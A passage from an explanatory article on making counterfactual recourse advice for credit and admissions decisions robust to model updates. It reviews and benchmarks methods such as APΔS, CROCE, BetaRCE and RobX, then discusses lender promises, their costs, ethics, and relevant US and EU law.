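Even if the 90% figure is correct, it is compatible with different patterns of failure. The bank will adopt a single new model, which might reject a tenth of the people the bank advised, or there might be a one in ten chance that the model rejects all of them.

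### Random changes to the weights

Training dozens of large networks is slow. *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Marzari, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method called APΔS, in which the bank instead copies its current network many times and changes every weight in each copy by a random amount within a limit. The number of copies that must all agree is calculated as before, and a share of 99.5% with 99.9% confidence requires 1,378.

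A probabilistic guarantee requires a smaller change from the applicant than an interval certificate does. In the two-feature example, protection against any fall of up to 0.4 in each weight cost 1.65. If each weight is equally likely to land anywhere between 0.6 and 1.4, moving to (1.28, 1.28) is enough to be accepted by 90% of the models, at a cost of 1.11.

Marzari and colleagues also prove that this guarantee and that of Hamman and colleagues cover different updates. Hamman and colleagues assume that the average future score equals the current one, but random weight changes can shift the average, though only by about 0.0001 in the example used for the proof. The difference in the other direction is much bigger, because networks trained from different random starts can make nearly the same predictions with completely different weights.

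### Two methods from 2026

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Changes*, work with networks that have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Their method looks for a point where the average score across this distribution is at least $1 - \delta$ and the scores vary little. When new data arrive, the distribution shifts, and they prove that the new average score is at least

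$$(1 - \delta) - 2\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}}$$

where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution has moved. If $\delta$ is 0.05, this stays above the threshold of 0.5 only while $D_{KL}$ is below about 0.1. For a network with 1,000 independent weights, that allows each weight to move by about 1.4% of its own standard deviation. In their published example the bound held through five updates, but each one added only 1% of the data at a very low learning rate, and $D_{KL}$ never exceeded 0.0005. A bank also can't know $D_{KL}$ when it gives the advice, because the update hasn't happened yet.

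Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026) propose the other method, CROCE, in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*. They train 40 models on resampled data and average their scores for each person. A generative model then learns what people look like at each level of this average, and the method searches for the nearest realistic profile whose average is above a chosen minimum. The paper sometimes describes this minimum as the share of models that agree, but the two can differ. An average of 0.7 could mean that all 40 models score the person at 0.7 and accept them, or that 28 models score them at 1 and the other 12 score them at 0 and reject them.

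CROCE has no formal guarantee, but it did best in the tests in its own paper. In one hard test, the researchers trained the new models only on resampled records that the original model had never seen. At the strictest setting, neural networks retrained this way on the home-equity data accepted 98% of CROCE's recourses and 79% of BetaRCE's. CROCE's recourses had a higher average cost, at 3.2 compared with 1.9 for BetaRCE's.

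### Eight kinds of update, one test

Each of these papers uses its own set of test updates, so their figures can't be compared. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tests the same recourses on the same updated models. The benchmark uses four datasets, on breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit. For each dataset, the researchers trained five small neural networks. They then built 25 updated versions of each network for each of eight kinds of update, or 4,000 updated models in all. They did not use these updated models to generate the recourses.

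They also measured how many predictions each kind of update changed on the test data, averaged over the four datasets:

| Kind of update | What the researchers did | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data | Drew a new training set from the old one, with repeats | 4.92% |
| New architecture | Changed the network's width or depth | 4.69% |
| New random start | Changed only the seed | 4.57% |
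| Changed labels | Flipped the outcomes of 1% to 10% of the records | 3.69% |
| New training settings | Changed the optimiser, learning rate or weight penalty | 3.10% |
| Added data | Added some or all of a reserved set of records | 2.18% |
| Deleted data | Removed 1% to 10% of the records at random | 1.87% |
| Small weight changes | Moved each weight at random, by at most 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.95% |

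The last kind is the one that weight-based certificates cover, and it changes the fewest predictions.

They compared six robust methods with two baselines: the gradient search of Wachter and colleagues, and the nearest accepted record in the training data. The next table shows the share of recourses that stayed valid, averaged over the eight kinds of update. The cost, in brackets, is the average change per feature relative to how much that feature typically varies.

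| Method | Breast cancer | Diabetes | Wine | Home-equity credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 67.8% (1.16) | 58.6% (0.45) | 60.2% (0.31) | 52.1% (0.44) |
| Nearest accepted record | 94.8% (1.55) | 85.9% (1.20) | 82.0% (0.72) | 83.1% (0.86) |
| ROAR | 94.9% (1.23) | 93.2% (1.31) | 93.1% (0.41) | 92.7% (0.48) |
| Robust Bayesian Recourse | 77.1% (1.10) | 81.7% (0.54) | 76.5% (0.33) | 66.8% (0.49) |
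| APΔS | 58.5% (0.69) | 83.5% (0.28) | 95.7% (0.24) | 94.7% (0.36) |
| BetaRCE | 97.0% (1.86) | 99.3% (1.13) | 97.1% (0.53) | 97.8% (0.92) |
| Interval certificates | 98.5% (1.57) | 97.9% (1.34) | 98.9% (0.86) | 99.2% (0.95) |
| RobX, moderate | 99.9% (1.92) | 100% (1.36) | 99.9% (0.80) | 100% (0.96) |
| RobX, strict | 100% (2.62) | 100% (2.32) | 100% (1.30) | 100% (1.37) |

The strict version of RobX was the most robust method on every dataset, but it also required the largest changes. On home-equity credit it required almost four times as much change as APΔS. The moderate version was practically as robust and required about a quarter to two fifths less change, so most of the extra change under the strict version produced no measurable gain in robustness on this benchmark.

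Survival rates differ greatly between kinds of update, which the averages don't show. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of the recourses from APΔS survived small weight changes, but only 16% survived a new architecture and 11% a new random start. For the gradient search, which is not designed for robustness, survival ranged from 96% under small weight changes to 50% under a new random start. Across every combination of dataset and update, survival was above 91% for BetaRCE, at least 95% for the interval method, and at least 99.4% for RobX.

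The table counts only advice that the current model accepts, which raises the figures for two of the methods. On the wine data, the current network rejected 27% of ROAR's recommendations, so only 68% of the people who asked for advice got a recommendation that worked both before an update and, on average, after one. APΔS ran out of time for 10% of the breast-cancer cases, and counting these lowers its figure from 58.5% to 53.1%.

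BetaRCE's results look better here than in the CROCE tests, where 79% of its recourses on home-equity credit survived the hard update. This is probably because the updates differ. The benchmark's resampled models were trained on the same records as the original, so they resemble the 32 models that BetaRCE used. Models trained on entirely different people resemble them less, and a bank that retrains on this year's borrowers is probably closer to that case.

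### Why the failures don't refute the certificates

The APΔS certificate covers networks whose weights lie within a certain distance of the current ones. To set that distance on the breast-cancer data, Kostrzewa and Zięba gave the network ten small updates on new records and took the largest change in any weight, about 0.0075. Networks trained independently from new random starts were 0.62 to 0.71 away, so the 11% is for models the certificate does not cover. The 94% under small weight changes is also consistent with a 99.5% guarantee, because three of the five sizes of change in that test were larger than 0.0075.

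Widening the limit on weight changes doesn't help. With limits large enough to include the independently trained networks, APΔS found no advice for anyone tested on the breast-cancer and diabetes data, though the test was small, with five cases for each of three networks. Changing every weight at random by up to 0.7 mostly produces networks that no bank would use, and no advice can meet the guarantee's requirement of working on nearly all of them.

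Certificates can also get too much credit for recourses that survive. Between 97.9% and 99.2% of the interval method's recourses survived, although its certificate did not cover most of the updates. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the networks, and a different procedure could invalidate many of the same recourses without contradicting the certificate. The method also tends to recommend real records, which may explain part of its success, since recommending the nearest accepted record did fairly well without a certificate.

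Searching for points that pass the test causes a problem here too. Kostrzewa and Zięba retested each APΔS recommendation on a fresh sample of changed networks. On the wine data, nearly all requests produced advice that passed the first test, but only 78% produced advice that also passed the second. Some of the failures could be bad luck, because a point fails if even one of the 1,378 networks rejects it, though the other 99.9% accept it.

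### Updates trained on people who followed the advice

None of the eight kinds of update involved training on people who had followed the advice. The "added data" came from the same original dataset, and the researchers set it aside before anyone received a recommendation. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the shifts that recourse itself causes, and RobX's near-perfect scores don't show how well it handles them.

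RobX's large margins would give some protection. In the earlier GitHub example, the refitted model rejected the very active group once newcomers made up more than 45% of it. If RobX had directed newcomers to a level of activity where 95% of people were good engineers, rather than 75%, that limit would have been 60%. If an employer gave everyone the same advice, the share of newcomers could still exceed 60%, and each applicant would have put in more effort before being rejected.

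BetaRCE could in principle cover this case, because the bank decides which updates to sample. The bank could add simulated followers to its training data and train the 32 models on the result. It would have to assume a repayment rate for those followers, and choosing that rate would be the hard part. Stępka and colleagues sampled only updates that changed the architecture, resampled the data or changed the seed.

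## Promises by the decision maker, and what the law requires

The methods in the last two sections are meant to give advice that will still work under whatever model the bank adopts next. But the bank chooses that model and can make exceptions to it. Suppose it promises the applicant in the two-feature example a loan for reaching (1, 1), then changes the weights to 1.2 and 0.6. The new model rejects the applicant, but the bank can still lend to them as promised. The applicant then needs no safety margin, so the effort stays at 0.71, and the bank can use its new model for everyone else. Under such a promise, the bank bears the burden of the update instead of the applicant.

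### Forms the promise can take

Wachter and colleagues suggested a contract that would bind the bank to honour its offer for a set period. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) says that Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat every counterfactual explanation as a promise, even if the model changes. This is stronger than their original proposal, which says only that companies "could contractually agree" to this. Barocas and colleagues don't say whether such a law would be right, but they point out that without some guarantee the advice might not serve its purpose, because the recommended changes can take a long time.

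Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, make a more detailed proposal that borrows two rules from criminal law. Their example is a student who spends a year retaking classes to reach the grade average required for a computer science degree, and then finds that the university has raised the requirement because more people want to enrol. In the United States, a new law can't be applied retroactively to the disadvantage of the accused, so by analogy a recommendation would stay valid for ever or until a stated expiry date. In Europe, the accused gets the milder of the old and new laws, so the student would face whichever requirement is lower. When neither rule is clearly milder, the person would choose.

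In the two-feature example, neither model is milder, because the old weights favour some people and the new weights favour others. The table shows three people whom the bank advised to reach (1, 1). The first did so, and the other two made different changes to their features.

| Where they end up | Old score | New score | Bank honours its target | Bank uses the old model | Applicant chooses the model |
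|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.0 | 1.8 | accept | accept | accept |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2.0 | 1.5 | reject | accept | accept |
| (1.6, 0.3) | 1.9 | 2.1 | accept | reject | accept |

A bank that honours only its target still accepts the third person, because that person passes the new model. Letting applicants choose protects the most people but costs the bank the most.

The first policy is also the easiest to run, because the bank needs only a copy of its letter. The other policies require the bank to keep the old model working. Wachter and colleagues recommend archiving old models, or at least logging their state, because nobody can check a past decision otherwise. An archived model can cause legal trouble if people whose records were used to train it later ask for deletion.

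The letter has to be precise. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that tells an applicant to earn more. The applicant does so by changing jobs, but the lender's model also counts length of employment, which the letter didn't mention and which the new job resets to zero. The lender could then say that the applicant had not met the terms. A usable promise would therefore list what must stay the same as well as what must change, and give a deadline long enough to make the changes.

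A third option is to limit the updates. The bank could promise that until a certain date the threshold will stay at 2 and the weights will change by no more than 0.4 in total. Someone who reaches (1.25, 1.25), at a cost of 1.06, would then be certain of a loan. The bank would have to wait until that date to adopt weights of 1.2 and 0.6, because that is a total change of 0.6. This is probably an inefficient way to protect the few people who hold advice, since it delays a better model for every applicant.

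The bank could also update its model freely, reject the returning applicant, and pay them for the wasted effort. Whether it would prefer this depends on how much honouring the loan would cost.

### The cost of honouring a loan

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 and a default loses it 5,000. If a share $p$ of borrowers repay, the average result per loan is

$$1{,}000\,p - 5{,}000\,(1 - p) = 6{,}000\,p - 5{,}000$$

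The bank breaks even when $p$ is 5/6, meaning that about 83% of borrowers repay. Now suppose that 1,000 people carry out their advice and the new model accepts 800 of them. The promise matters only for the other 200. If 75% of those repay, the bank loses an average of 500 on each honoured loan, or 100,000 in total.

| Share who repay | Average result per honoured loan | Result for 200 loans |
|---|---|---|
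| 60% | −1,400 | −280,000 |
| 75% | −500 | −100,000 |
| 80% | −200 | −40,000 |
| 85% | +100 | +20,000 |
| 90% | +400 | +80,000 |

Each percentage point of repayment is worth 60 per loan. If better advice raised the rate from 75% to 85%, the bank would gain 600 per borrower. It could spend up to that much per borrower on, say, debt counselling and still do no worse than by honouring the original advice. Above 83%, an accurate model would accept these people anyway, so the promise would cost nothing. A lender can therefore make the promise cheaply if it recommends only changes that really improve repayment, but not if it tells people to open a dummy credit card account.

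The new model may also be wrong about the 200, and the bank would find out by honouring their loans. About 33 of the 200 would default at the break-even repayment rate and about 50 at a 75% rate, a difference large enough for a bank to notice.

The larger danger is that many of the promised loans default at once. A lender often tightens its model because the economy has worsened, which is also when people who followed its advice are least able to repay. If the repayment rate fell to 60%, the loss on the same 200 loans would be 280,000. An expiry date and a cap on the number of outstanding offers both limit this risk. US mortgage lenders already manage a similar risk when they lock a borrower's interest rate for a few weeks, though a rate lock doesn't promise approval.

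A bank could also keep its promise and recover the loss by charging borrowers more. To break even at 75% repayment, it would need to earn about 1,667 on each repaid loan instead of 1,000, even if the higher price caused no extra defaults. Barocas and colleagues point out that counterfactual explanations usually treat the outcome as a yes or a no, although lenders also set the interest rate, and that a lender free to choose the rate on which it bases its advice might pick the most profitable one. A promise of a loan therefore gives an applicant little assurance unless it states the rate.

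When repayment is poor, compensating applicants is cheaper for the bank than honouring their loans. Suppose an applicant spent 300 on a course that the bank recommended. At a 75% repayment rate, an honoured loan loses 500 on average, so refunding the fee costs less. The two cost the same when $5{,}000 - 6{,}000p = 300$, at a repayment rate $p$ of about 78%, so a bank free to choose would honour the loans above that rate and pay refunds below it. The refund doesn't return the applicant's time or provide the loan. But at 75% repayment, one in four of these borrowers would default, which can hurt them for years, so the loan isn't always the better remedy for the applicant.

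A university with 40 places has a different problem. In the earlier example, 30 rejected applicants reached the old cutoff. If the university had promised to admit them, they would take 30 of the 40 places, leaving 10 for everyone else. The university would lose nothing, but other applicants, who never agreed to the arrangement, would miss out. To avoid this, the university would have to create extra places or make fewer promises. It could never safely make more than 40 binding offers, or more than 20 if it wanted to keep half its places open.

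### Who should bear the loss

Without a promise, applicants bear the whole loss when an update means their effort no longer counts. There is a good practical case for moving at least part of that loss to the lender, which decides when to update, knows how often its past advice has failed, and can spread the loss across its loans. If it makes 10,000 loans a year, a loss of 100,000 comes to 10 per loan, whereas each of the 200 applicants may have lost a year of evening classes.

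Venkatasubramanian and Alfano add an ethical case based on planning. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better-paid job, and the job to support a family, so one rejection can undo the plan. They cite a Federal Reserve survey in which 46% of US adults couldn't meet a \$400 emergency without borrowing or selling something, which leaves them little room to try again.

They describe recourse as a *modally robust* good, the philosopher Philip Pettit's term for a good that delivers its benefit across many ways that things might have gone. Friendship is an example, because a friend helps you even when it is inconvenient. On this view, recourse that works only if the bank happens not to retrain its model is a poor example of recourse. For readers who don't judge actions by their consequences, they also argue from dignity. Respecting people includes treating them as capable of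 choosing their own goals and planning for them, and people can't make such plans if nobody can tell them what a decision depends on.

These arguments show that advice should be dependable, but they don't require it to last forever. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano accept expiry dates because a person can plan around a deadline. Their suggested letter to a rejected applicant includes an expiry date and an instruction to appeal if the applicant already meets the target, since the bank's data may be wrong.

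The comparison with criminal law is looser. The rule against retroactive laws stops a state from punishing people for what was legal when they did it, but a bank that declines a loan isn't punishing anyone. An applicant who gave up evenings for a year to follow the advice in a bank's letter is more like someone who spends money because of another person's promise. That comparison supports honouring advice that people acted on, but not keeping the old rules for someone who did nothing.

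*From Explanation to Recommendation* takes its ethical standards from the capability approach, which asks what people are really able to do and be, and applies them to whether advice should offer diverse options. By the same standard, a list of five ways to get a loan adds little to what a person can do if none of them works after the next model update.

One objection to binding the lender is that it will protect itself by giving worse advice. In the two-feature example, a bank that had to keep its promises might tell people to reach (1.25, 1.25) instead of (1, 1), so that few of them would need the promise. It might also give vaguer advice, or none where the law allows. Barocas and colleagues stress that choosing what to disclose gives decision makers a new kind of power, and that lenders, unlike lawyers, have no duty to use it in the person's interest. A rule that made advice binding without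 requiring lenders to give it could easily leave applicants with less useful advice.

A promise can also reward gaming, which is why König and colleagues object to honouring advice that doesn't lead to real improvement. Tying the promise to an action instead of a number partly addresses this, because "Repay this loan in full by June" is harder to game than "raise your credit score by 40 points". If the applicant does exactly what the letter asked and is still a poor risk, the advice was wrong.

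Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also answer a broader objection, that recourse distracts from the insecurity that makes one rejection so damaging and gives another task to the people with the least time and money. They reply that society can provide recourse and reduce insecurity, and that people who can hire a lawyer or call in a favour already have recourse. A written promise would give others a little of that recourse.

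It seems fairest for the lender to bear the risk of its own updates until a stated date, provided the applicant honestly did what it asked, and for the applicant to bear the risk after that. This only works if the organisation that gives the advice also makes the decision. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that a consulting firm or independent coach can't bind the institution, and think such advisers should at least warn people clearly that the rules may change.

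### What US law gives a rejected borrower

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to tell rejected applicants why they were turned down or that they have a right to ask. Barocas and colleagues quote the act's legislative history, which expresses the hope that rejected applicants would "learn where and how their credit status is deficient", but the notice often falls short of that.

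Under *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for the regulation, a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant after receiving a complete application. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender must include a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness is hard to see. But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived there for too long or too short a time.

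The reasons needn't describe the easiest way to be accepted, either. The commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the minimum. Suppose those people average 1.4 on income and 0.7 on savings in the two-feature example. An applicant at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.9 below those averages on income and 0.2 below on savings, so the notice gives income as the main reason. The applicant could reach the threshold of 2 by raising savings alone, but the notice wouldn't include that option or a target for either feature.

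A notice that gives the applicant no target leaves the lender nothing to honour when it changes its model. Even when a lender makes a counteroffer, such as a smaller loan, the commentary to Regulation B says the lender need not hold it open for 90 days or any other period. If an applicant reapplies and the new model rejects them, they get a new notice with new reasons.

Two CFPB circulars explained how these rules apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, said that lenders must give specific reasons even if their algorithm is hard to interpret. The second, from 2023, said that they couldn't simply tick the nearest item on a sample form if it didn't reflect the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* and its Federal Register notice (CFPB, 2025).

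America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final", but that the bureau will not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime. The duty to give accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the act and the regulation, though lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the bureau would apply that duty to machine learning.

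Regulation B has changed since then. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a rule of April 22, 2026, which took effect on July 21 according to NCLC, a consumer-law organisation. The summary mentions no change to rejection notices. But the rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the act doesn't cover practices that are neutral on their face but harm a protected group more. Suppose an update cancelled far more of the advice given to women than of the advice given to men. Before the rule, a woman whose recourse failed could have tried to challenge that pattern under Regulation B without showing that the lender meant to discriminate, but it appears she no longer can.

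Colorado went further than federal law with its 2024 act on AI in important decisions, including those about loans, jobs and housing. As passed, it required companies to tell rejected people the principal reasons and the AI system's role, and to offer them a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to a human where feasible. Legislators then postponed its start from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and have continued to debate a replacement, so companies' duties today may differ. The 2024 text doesn't require a company to keep its model unchanged or to honour earlier advice. An appeal could help someone whose second rejection was based on a mistake, but not someone a new model had correctly rejected by its own standard.

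### What EU law gives a rejected applicant

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. They can ask for a human to intervene, give their view, contest the decision and ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Wachter and colleagues argued that these rights don't include a binding right to have an individual decision explained, because the regulation mentions such an explanation only in a non-binding recital. They also concluded that the regulation doesn't aim to help people get a better result next time.

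The first of those conclusions is out of date. On February 27, 2025, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in case C-203/22, in which an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision was reached that enables them to understand and challenge it.

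The ruling also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. Mondaq quotes its finding that it may be enough to explain how "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough.

An explanation of this kind describes a decision already made. "If your income had been £45,000, we would have accepted you" can still be true of the old model after the bank has replaced it, so the bank could satisfy the court and retrain the model the next day. The Austrian case also shows why a promise can be hard to obtain even from a willing company. Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment but the phone operator made the decision, and a promise from one wouldn't bind the other.

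The right to contest is more useful to someone whose recourse has failed. They could challenge the second rejection and show a human reviewer the advice they had followed. But Wachter and colleagues found four possible readings of what contesting involves, ranging from a new decision by a person who ignores the algorithm to another run of the algorithm with no human involved. Under the last reading, the new model would reject the applicant again. None of the four requires the decision maker to apply the old standard.

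Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people significantly affected by a decision that relies on certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, screen job applicants or decide on admission to education. They can ask the organisation that made the decision for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rights over automated decisions, this right applies even when a human makes the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

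Article 86 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Shortly before that, the EU amended the act. The amendment came into force on July 27 and gives businesses more time to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for systems used in lending, hiring and admissions is December 2, 2027. The related duty to tell people that an organisation is using a high-risk system on them also has a grace period, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force*.

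The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act from the postponed requirements, so it probably kept its original date. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. A delay would matter little for decisions by later models, since Article 86 only requires an explanation of a past decision and does not limit later ones.

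### Whether anyone has had to keep such a promise

None of these laws requires an organisation to accept someone because they did what an earlier explanation suggested, and neither does the CJEU's ruling or the CFPB's guidance. Wachter and colleagues, Barocas and colleagues, and Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose binding promises, but they name no lender, regulator or court that has enforced an offer of recourse.

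The nearest thing in practice is probably Path to Apple Card, but Apple runs that programme voluntarily.

Ordinary contract law might protect some applicants. A lender that wrote "if you reach this income by June 2028, we will lend you £10,000 at 7%" would be making something close to an offer, and US courts can sometimes enforce a clear promise that a person reasonably relied on to their detriment, even without a full contract. A counterfactual explanation is a statement about the past, and a Regulation B notice may be only a few words long, so neither gives a court much to enforce. An applicant who is about to spend two years following a lender's advice would benefit from asking for a written promise with a deadline and an interest rate.
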